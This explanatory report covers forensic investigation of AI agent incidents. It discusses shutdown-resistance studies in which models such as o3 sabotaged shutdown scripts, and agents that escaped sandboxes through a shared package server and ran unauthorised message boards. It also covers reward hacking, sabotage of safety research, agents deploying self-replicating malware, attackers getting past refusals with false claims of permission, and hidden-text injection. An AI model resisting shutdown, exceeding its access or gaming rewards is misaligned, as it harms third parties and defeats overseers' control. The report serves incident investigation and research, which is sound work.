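The more changes an investigator tests, the more likely it is that one will appear to matter by chance. If the investigator tests 20 irrelevant edits, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, there is a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The investigator should choose the edits and define the behaviour in advance, then repeat any surprising result with new runs.

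These calculations also assume that runs don't influence each other. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 35%. But later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

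An investigator can calculate the rate of a behaviour from past transcripts, without rerunning the agent, as long as the total includes only runs in which the behaviour was possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems. The search found four cases, all of which the company already knew about. A rate of four in 481 million would be too low, because the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and far fewer agents can have been working on a hacking task with a live connection.

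### Did the models want to survive?

The best-documented dispute of this kind began in July 2025 with Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. The researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems and, partway through, showed them a notice that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs.

Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown, which reduced the resistance but didn't always end it. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests, even though it had been told to allow it with the task unfinished. All the models tested resisted substantially more often when the prompt warned that they would "never run again". Palisade thought this warning was so unrealistic that the models had probably recognised it as fiction, so the increase may not reflect a survival drive, although it looks like one.

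The models' own explanations were little help. Many said they had needed to finish the task, but one claimed to have followed instructions to override the shutdown, when it had been told to do the opposite.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected a simpler cause, that the models had two orders with no clear priority between them. For *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), the team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. It counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the next task, which triggered the shutdown.

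| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. The test in the last row of the table is especially convincing because it kept the original instructions and removed only the conflict. If Gemini had been trying to survive, it should have resisted in that test too.

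The increase from 84% to 100% is harder to interpret because the new instructions both set the priority and told the model to keep requesting tasks. The team had seen that Gemini sometimes did nothing after the notice because it interpreted inaction as compliance. Some of the failures in the 84% condition may therefore have been misunderstandings about how to obey.

The replacement threat is also a weaker test than it looks. The team added it to instructions that had already brought resistance to zero, so the result shows that clear instructions outweighed any wish to survive, but it doesn't rule out such a wish. Adding the threat to the 84% condition would have been more informative, because the rate could have risen or fallen. The team says a mild preference for survival remains possible.

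Another possible factor appears in Gemini's reasoning. In 33% of the non-compliant runs with the original instructions, and 89% of those with the warning, the reasoning included the idea that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. With the warning, the number of non-compliant runs without this idea fell from about 620 to fewer than 20. The team doesn't report how often the idea appeared in compliant runs, so it's unclear whether it caused the resistance.

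### Replies and newer models

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week replication by a course participant who ran Palisade's code on o4-mini. The model resisted in 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, so the set-ups may have differed. The model never resisted in 100 runs with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. This confirms that the prompts had a large effect, but the true rate could be as high as 3%, and the participant had changed several prompts at once.

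According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, Palisade's follow-up tested the newer models GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 alongside o3 and found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but often did not eliminate it. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its environment and found that they worked less well than the team's own prompts. The result evidently depends on differences in wording that most people would think don't change the meaning.

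Readers on LessWrong disagreed about what the experiments meant even when they accepted the numbers. One argued that "a shutdown would stop me from finishing" is the reasoning safety researchers fear, because it applies to almost any goal, and that clear instructions merely outweighed it. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a goal given in a prompt is much less worrying than one the model carries from task to task, since a developer can add an overriding rule to the prompt. Altered reruns can show which changes in the instructions affected the rate in this environment, but not how well such rules will work in others.

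The conflict between instructions explains most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance. The cause is less clear for the other models, and more recent results don't all fit the same explanation. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers nearly eliminated sabotage for self-preservation by removing language that stressed the importance of the goal. In a separate study, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a mechanism for shutting down another model it had a friendly history with. Dawn Song, who led that study, told Fortune that its prompts contained no goal-stressing language, so that wording can't explain the result, although another feature of the scenario might.

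### Explaining other misbehaviour

Researchers can use the same method to check a model's account of itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training a model to report the causes of its behaviour, using altered reruns to determine the right answers. In one example, a model explained a short program that multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With a `max` of 10 and a `min` of 5, the results run from 5 to 14. The model traced each step correctly, but about 87% of the time it summarised the range as ending at `max`.

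The format of these reports would suit an incident investigation. Each report starts with the behaviour and its normal rate, then lists the supported causes, with the edit that demonstrated each one and how much it changed the rate. It also lists the refuted explanations and the edits that made no difference. Publishing the refuted explanations saves others from proposing them again and shows how many were tried.

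The comparisons in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* are less precise. The hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure came from a preliminary test in which OpenAI replaced both the harness and the system prompt, so the prompt may account for most of the drop or almost none of it. OpenAI also varied the amount of reasoning agents were given during the original evaluation and found that those with more were more likely to join the message board. Persistence may have made them less scrupulous, but a longer run also gives agents more chances to find the board. An agent with a constant 1% chance per hour of finding it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 hours.

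The AISI incident allows a similar comparison. A faulty prompt had led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve their task within its limits. AISI considers this a likely contributor, but it wasn't a necessary condition, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. Rerunning the agents with the faulty and the corrected prompt could show how much the fault contributed.

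Researchers can also test many models in invented situations before anything goes wrong. Anthropic (2026) tested 14 models from six developers in simulations of agents acting against their operators. Such tests show which behaviours are possible, but how often a model shows a behaviour in an invented scenario is weak evidence of why a particular agent acted as it did in a real one.

### METR's proposal and the role of training

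In late July 2026, METR proposed that independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of serious incidents. It wants them to study a model's propensities, meaning what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the questions include how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people, whether instances colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also cover causes, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address it.

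To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved, recreate similar situations, interview staff and search the training data with classifiers. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The August investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered much of the first group, but not whether the agents would have done more serious harm or how the behaviour originated in training. Either question would be hard to settle from transcripts of the incident alone.

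METR also suggests training-data ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train the model again and compare how often the behaviour occurs. OpenAI's findings suggest good candidates for removal. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy. It found a way to reach the copy, submitted it as its own work and earned a reward. OpenAI also believes that agents learned to improvise message boards partly because it had trained them to cooperate through an official tool. Researchers could leave out the cooperation exercises and test whether agents still start such boards.

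OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run. The timing fits its explanation, but the model was learning many other things at the same time. An ablation would separate these influences better, but it would take much more compute.

The difference between models in an ablation can also come from chance in training. Suppose the original model attacks infrastructure in 12% of runs and the retrained one in 4%. Ten thousand reruns would measure both rates very precisely, but two models trained on identical data could also differ by several percentage points. Researchers need to train more than one model per condition to measure that variation, which may be too expensive for a leading model. They could instead retrain from a saved version that predates the suspected exercises, or use a smaller model, though its results may not carry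 over to the larger one.

### When the situation cannot be restored

A model may notice that it is being tested, which might raise or lower the rate of the behaviour. Gemini often suspected a puzzle when it resisted shutdown, and the suspicion may have made it more likely to resist. By contrast, Palisade cites Anthropic's finding that models showed more self-preservation when their reasoning described the situation as real. In AISI's tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6 but never started any unprompted. AISI couldn't rule out that the models had behaved better because they recognised the evaluation.

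An accurately restored transcript should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario would, because the details are real. Edits can add such clues, for example if later messages reply to one that the investigator has deleted. Investigators should check how often the model's reasoning mentions a test in both the original and the altered runs. If only the altered runs make the model suspicious, the comparison is no longer fair.

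In the Hugging Face case, much of the environment is gone because Hugging Face has rebuilt the affected machines and OpenAI has removed the package server from its agents' environment. Investigators could replay the saved messages to one agent and count how often it joins the attack. This would not show how the other agents would have responded if that agent had chosen differently, because the saved messages are fixed. To test the group, investigators would have to run hundreds of agents together, and 100 such experiments would give a sample size of 100, however many agents each contained.

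The main obstacle to rerunning the agents is that OpenAI has locked away the model behind most of the attack, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it. GPT-5.6 Sol remained available, but only a small minority of the agents ran on it. Reruns with Sol could explain how those agents behaved and suggest hypotheses about the rest. Until someone can run the main model again, investigators can only infer how each cause affected its behaviour.

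### Keeping the rerun contained

An agent that broke into a company may try again when it is rerun. Replay is the safest method because the harness doesn't execute the commands. The investigator should also replace any working passwords in the transcript with invalid ones in the same format.

If the agent needs a working environment, investigators should test whether they can reach anything outside it before they start the agent, including by indirect routes, and not rely on a statement that it has no internet access. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection, but the agents got out through a shared package server.

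OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk work, with independent network restrictions around each sandbox and around the cluster. It is also developing a tool that can stop all runs of a given type at once. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, since its earlier system raised the alarm only after data had left. For reruns, the investigator should also erase the environment after each run, so that no agent can leave a note or a password for the next. This protects the outside world and keeps the runs independent.

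Other precautions, such as a strict system prompt, can interfere with the experiment because the agent no longer runs under its original conditions. Wherever possible, the investigator should therefore restrict the agent through the network and the virtual machine, and leave its instructions unchanged.

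## Attributing the agent to a model, an operator and a developer

Reruns can show that an instruction or a message made a break-in more likely, but not who wrote it. To find the people behind ordinary malware, investigators ask who wrote the code. For an agent, they need to ask separately which model ran, who configured and launched the agent, who supplied the text that steered it, and who trained the model.

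*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the example of a financial advisory firm that deploys another company's AI assistant. The assistant has a system prompt, a document store, customers' histories and a tool for making transactions. If it makes a harmful transaction, the fault could lie in any of these parts or in the model, and the firm may control only some of them. The paper argues that access matters more to an investigation than the type of system. Investigators with white-box access can examine the weights, while those with black-box access can only send text to the system and read its replies.

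### Identifying seized weights

If investigators have a copy of the weights, they can compare its hash with the hashes of published models. A match identifies the exact release. But the hash changes if anyone compresses the model to fit on smaller hardware or fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples).

Investigators can then compare the weights themselves, because fine-tuning usually changes each one only slightly. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. Suppose a model has just two weights, (3, 4). Its cosine similarity is above 0.999 with a fine-tuned copy that has weights (3.1, 3.9), and 0 with an unrelated model that has weights (4, −3).

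Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its weights without changing its outputs. A good comparison between a seized model and a known one has to undo such changes first, much as normalisation does for metamorphic malware. Even then, it shows which model the seized one descends from, but not who modified it.

The weights on a machine may also belong to a different model from the one that broke in. In tests reported by Euronews (2026), researchers used commercial models to install the files of Qwen, an open-weight model, on other servers. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the tests and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Investigators would find Qwen on such a server even though another model had put it there, so they need to check whether the machine's GPU was busy when the agent issued its commands.

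### Identifying a model by its answers

Without the weights, investigators can question the model. *LLMmap* (2024) introduced a method that asks questions chosen to bring out differences between models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes the steps in its reproduction of the method:

1. Ask the model eight fixed questions and keep the first 650 characters of each answer.
2. Use a separate language model to turn each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. Join the two lists.
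3. Feed the eight joined lists into a trained neural network, which condenses them into a single list of 384 numbers, the fingerprint.
4. Compare this fingerprint with those of known models and rank the candidates by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

If each fingerprint had only two numbers, an unknown model's might be (4, 3), and those of three candidates might be (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−3, 4). The candidates' cosine distances from the unknown model are 0.04, 0.20 and 1, so the first ranks highest. However, some candidate always ranks highest, even if the model that ran is missing from the list.

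Fingerprinting can work well when the right model is among the candidates. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) used reinforcement learning to choose three questions that identified the model 93.89% of the time, which is similar to LLMmap's performance. It also tested a defence that rewords a model's answers while largely preserving their meaning, and this significantly reduced LLMmap's success. An operator who passes all output through such a filter may therefore defeat the test.

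Modified models are harder to trace. *Beyond QA Matching* tested LLMmap on 22 suspect models, and it ranked the correct parent model first for five of them and among the top three for 11. With so few suspects, the true rate for first place could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. The paper also argues for a rival method, and LLMmap's designers built it for a different task, recognising the model inside an application. But investigators may well have to trace modified models, because attackers use them.

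A figure such as 94% is easy to misread, as with the probes for rare traits. Suppose a test recognises Model X in 94% of the cases where X ran and wrongly reports X in 5% of the others. If other evidence suggests only a 10% chance that X ran, a match is right about 68% of the time.

All of this requires a model that still answers questions. Often the agent has gone, and investigators have only the commands it left behind.

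### Why coding style points to the model

Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026) describes a September 2026 break-in in which the attackers' working style changed overnight. At first, they entered commands averaging about 45 characters, made three typing errors in 110 actions, and ran the same blocked program five times in about 20 minutes. The next day, they submitted around 50 scripts in roughly two hours, with a median length of more than 500 characters and no typing errors. Some scripts began with comments that stated a hypothesis, cited earlier results and revised a previous conclusion.

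Symantec concluded with high confidence that the attackers had used AI. It had only moderate confidence that a person was copying text between an AI tool and the retailer's server. It inferred this from the timing of the submissions, which were at least seven seconds apart, with pauses of two to eight minutes before changes of strategy. An autonomous agent could also be slow, so moderate confidence seems right. Symantec couldn't identify the model, and a change in comment style suggested there may have been more than one.

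The typing errors and stubborn repetition are traces of a person. The later scripts contain far fewer such traces because a model chose their layout, comments and error messages. These choices may help identify the model, but not its user. An operator could also plant a false trace by asking a model to imitate someone else's style, which would take less effort than forging the header in Olympic Destroyer.

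A shared staging server linked the attackers to an August intrusion at another organisation, where Symantec saw no sign of AI.

### Traces of the operator

An operator's own words are more likely to survive in prompts than in code. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected prompt logs that AI tools such as Claude Code and Cursor had left on attackers' computers. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini et al., 2026) reports that most of the attackers overcame a model's objections by saying they had permission. A false claim of permission suggests that the operator knew it was needed. But the logs also included people looking for software flaws to report, and some of them may have had permission, so investigators should ask the owner of the targeted system whether they gave it.

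Harness settings show how much freedom the operator gave the agent, including which tools it could use and when it had to ask for approval. An investigator should compare them with the package's defaults, because a setting left at its default reveals little about the operator, but someone had to choose to turn off an approval step.

Accounts, payments and hosting records can point to a person, but each can mislead on its own because accounts can be shared, cards stolen and servers rented under false names. The evidence is much stronger if the person who paid for a server also logged in to it from the connection they use for private email. Access keys are weaker evidence. Those in APT28's malware, for example, led to people who had lost them.

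Companies can make attribution easier before an incident. Lowenstein Sandler suggests checking whether each account or key used by an agent belongs to one system, with a stated purpose, owner and period of authorisation. If five agents share a key, its login records can't show which of them acted.

### The agent that looked for exposed models

In October 2026, Symantec reported an agent that criminals had built to run on other people's models. The company had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). During the summer, the operators mistook it for a real model and sent it their entire working prompt.

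The prompt told the model to find targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The agent had about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. People therefore chose the purpose and built the tools, but let the model choose the steps and many of the targets. Symantec's researchers said in Poireault (2026), *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, "An operator can hand the model a goal and let it work."

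The decoy did not run the tools, so the capture is excellent evidence of what the operators wanted but doesn't show that their agent ever completed an attack. Symantec published no names, and hijacking a model makes the operators hard to identify. When the agent uses a stranger's model, the account and the bills belong to that stranger, whom a careless investigator might mistake for the attacker. But the harness has to send its instructions to the hijacked model, so if the owner's server logs requests, the owner may have the operators' full prompt without knowing it.

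A day later, the decoy received a request from another address to decode a hidden script that would have installed software to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. The timing and the interest in mining suggest the same operators, but this link is weak by itself because the decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses and many criminals mine Monero. Mining scripts usually specify an account to receive the coins. That account would be a better lead, although Monero is designed to conceal who pays whom.

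### Anthropic's report on AI worms

Another October report, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), describes laboratory tests of whether models could copy themselves to cheap internet-connected devices such as Android TV boxes. A model with nine billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps needed for replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that the researchers had removed some security steps from these tests.

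These experiments were designed to measure replication, so they show what models can do when directed to replicate. Zhou and Freeman expected that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026, and small self-replicating models would be possible soon after.

Such a worm would leave few traces of its operator. It would carry its weights or download them from a public site, so it would need no account with a model company. The download site's logs might help, but they would mostly list infected devices. The best evidence would be on the first machine, but that evidence might be gone by the time anyone noticed the worm. Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of copies would take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month, and many systems delete their logs within that time.

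### When nobody ordered the attack

Schneider and Breitinger (2020) considered attribution for AI systems in *Towards AI Forensics*, well before language-model agents were common. They asked whether the AI system caused the incident and, if so, why. The order matters because bad intentions are irrelevant if the system didn't cause the harm. Even if it did, it's possible that nobody intended the harm.

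They argue that an attacker may find it easier to manipulate an AI system than to write malicious software. For example, the attacker could train an existing system to find a particular victim instead of programming a face detector to do it. They call such a system "malicious by design". Its purpose would be in its weights, not in any code. The attacker could also disguise the attack by resetting the system or its objective afterwards. The core of an AI system may exist only as data, whereas people often leave fingerprints or DNA.

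When a system acts without oversight, investigators can't tell from harmless instructions or harmful behaviour alone whether the people behind it intended harm, so they have to examine the trained system as well. Schneider and Breitinger demonstrated this kind of examination by searching an image-recognition network's activations for concepts they had not been told about. Their demonstration falls far short of explaining an agent that has worked for days, but the distinction between causing harm and intending it applies equally to such an agent.

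SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment with three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. Researchers told each instance to translate a shared Python program into a different programming language. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. The researchers had created the conflict, but the task they assigned was an ordinary programming job.

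Investigators could not tell these three agents apart even with a perfect model fingerprint, because all three ran on the same model. Investigators would need each agent's transcript and the login records of its machine.

The person who supplied a steering text may be an outsider, such as someone who wrote a web page or an email. Investigators can look for the text's editing history, earlier copies and the account that posted it. A displayed name is poor evidence of who wrote the text, as it was on the OpenAI agents' message board. Even the true author may not have meant to influence an agent. For example, someone may carelessly publish a password in a guide for colleagues without intending anyone to use it for a break-in.

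The developer is usually the easiest party to name, because companies publish their models under their own names. It is harder to decide how much of the behaviour came from that company's training. Biasini and colleagues saw an attacker abandon a model that refused and switch to an uncensored version, which completed the task. If a third party removed the refusals, the original developer tested a model that behaved differently. The companies under investigation hold most of the records needed to settle this, such as training data and earlier versions.

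### What a court or regulator would need

The basic requirement is a chain of custody, which records who collected each item, when and how, and everyone who has held it since. Investigators hash a file when they seize it and again before they analyse it, to show that nobody has changed it in between. As with a chained log, matching hashes don't show that the entries were true when they were written.

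Another expert should be able to repeat the analysis and get the same result. For a fingerprint test, that means keeping the questions, the answers, the list of candidate models and the exact software. A hosted model may change or disappear before the trial, so the recorded answers may be all the other side can check.

Experts should also state their confidence in each finding separately, as Symantec did for the retailer. How much confidence is required depends on the proceedings. A civil court might accept the 68% match described above as showing that Model X probably ran, but the match would fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial.

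In American federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party authenticate a computer's output by showing that the system produces accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902 has let a qualified person certify computer-generated records and copies verified by hash in writing, so that person often doesn't have to testify. Authentication establishes that a record is what a party claims it is, but its contents may still be wrong. British courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters relying on records from Horizon, an accounting system that turned out to be faulty.

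The proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707, published for comment in August 2025, would go further. If a party offered machine-generated conclusions without an expert witness, the court would have to apply the reliability test it uses for experts. The rule would probably cover a language model's summary of 1,300 transcripts. Under the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

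An agent's reasoning doesn't fit neatly into the existing rules of evidence. American courts restrict hearsay, which is roughly a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. But the rule covers statements by people, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that a map marker automatically placed by Google Earth was not hearsay. If judges treat an agent's reasoning the same way, the hearsay rule won't keep it out, and its reliability will matter more. The operator's prompts are a person's statements, but if the operator is the defendant, prosecutors can generally use them against him.

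### Whether missing intent weakens the case

When neither the code nor the prompt mentions an attack, defence lawyers have a serious argument that their client did not intend one. Investigators can infer intent from a routine that collects card numbers, but not from a general-purpose harness. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. An operator who told an agent to pass a test may never have thought of another company's servers, and the developer is even further removed from the access.

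The opposing view is that investigators have been looking for intent in the wrong place. The operators' aims are clearer from the prompt in Symantec's decoy than they are from most malware. Permissions, ignored warnings and messages sent during the run can also show what an operator knew. Many legal claims don't require intent. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that when an agent has violated a platform's terms, breach of those terms may be the most immediate legal claim. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute that it caused the harm or that they could have foreseen it. The EU's new product liability rules, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software and don't require proof of fault. However, they protect individuals, so a company could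 not use them if an agent attacked its servers.

Losey adds that, after the July attack, a company can no longer say that nobody knew agents might escape a test and attack real systems, and that what it did after one incident may become evidence in the next. He also points out that good records can clear a company of an exaggerated accusation.

The absence of evidence of intent in the code therefore weakens a criminal case most when the prompts, settings and messages are innocent too. If the prompt asks for stolen passwords, that absence hardly matters. A case against a developer will more often depend on whether the developer could have foreseen the behaviour and took reasonable precautions. Lowenstein Sandler notes that whether the *agent* understood that it was attacking real systems may bear on foreseeability and supervision, but does not by itself settle the legal question of intent.

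### An invented case

Suppose an agent breaks into a shipping company and copies its customer list to a rented server. Police seize the server and find a harness, a file of weights and complete transcripts. The agent had been prompted to collect shipping companies' contact details from public websites. At 02:06 it read a web page with hidden text containing a password and a suggestion to use it. The agent logged in at 02:10 and reported this to its operator at 02:50. The reply, sent from the operator's account, was "carry on". The agent began copying the list at 03:05.

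| Question | Finding and confidence | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model ran? | A modified version of the open-weight Model M (high). A hosted model took over from 02:30 to 02:50 (moderate) | The weights closely resemble M's, and the GPU was busy during the other commands. For those 20 minutes it was idle, and the server contacted a model service | Another program may have been using the GPU |
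| Who configured and launched the agent? | The customer who rented the server (high) | A card payment, and logins from the customer's home connection before and during the run | Somebody else in the home may have used the account. The key for the hosted model is no help, because someone stole it from a dental practice |
| Who supplied the text that steered it? | The customer wrote the prompt (high). The hidden text contributed to the login (high), but its author is unknown | The agent read the page four minutes before the login. In reruns it logged in 48 times out of 100 with the text and three times without it | The website's owner may not have written the hidden text |
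| Who trained the model? | The company that published M trained the original (high). An unknown person modified it | The published weights, and a matching modified file on a public website under a pseudonym | The person who uploaded the file may have copied someone else's work |

The words "carry on" are the most important evidence against the customer. They suggest that he knew about the login and let the agent continue, 15 minutes before it copied the list. They don't show that he wanted the 02:10 login, so a prosecutor should treat the login and the copying as separate acts. The defence will ask whether he read the report before answering, and the harness may have recorded when he opened it.

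The reruns help him with the login, but they don't clear the model, which still used a password without permission in three of 100 runs when the hidden text was absent. Investigators could run the published version in the same situation to find out whether that tendency came from the company behind M or from whoever modified the model. Even if the published version never logged in across 100 runs, that would only just rule out a rate of 3%.
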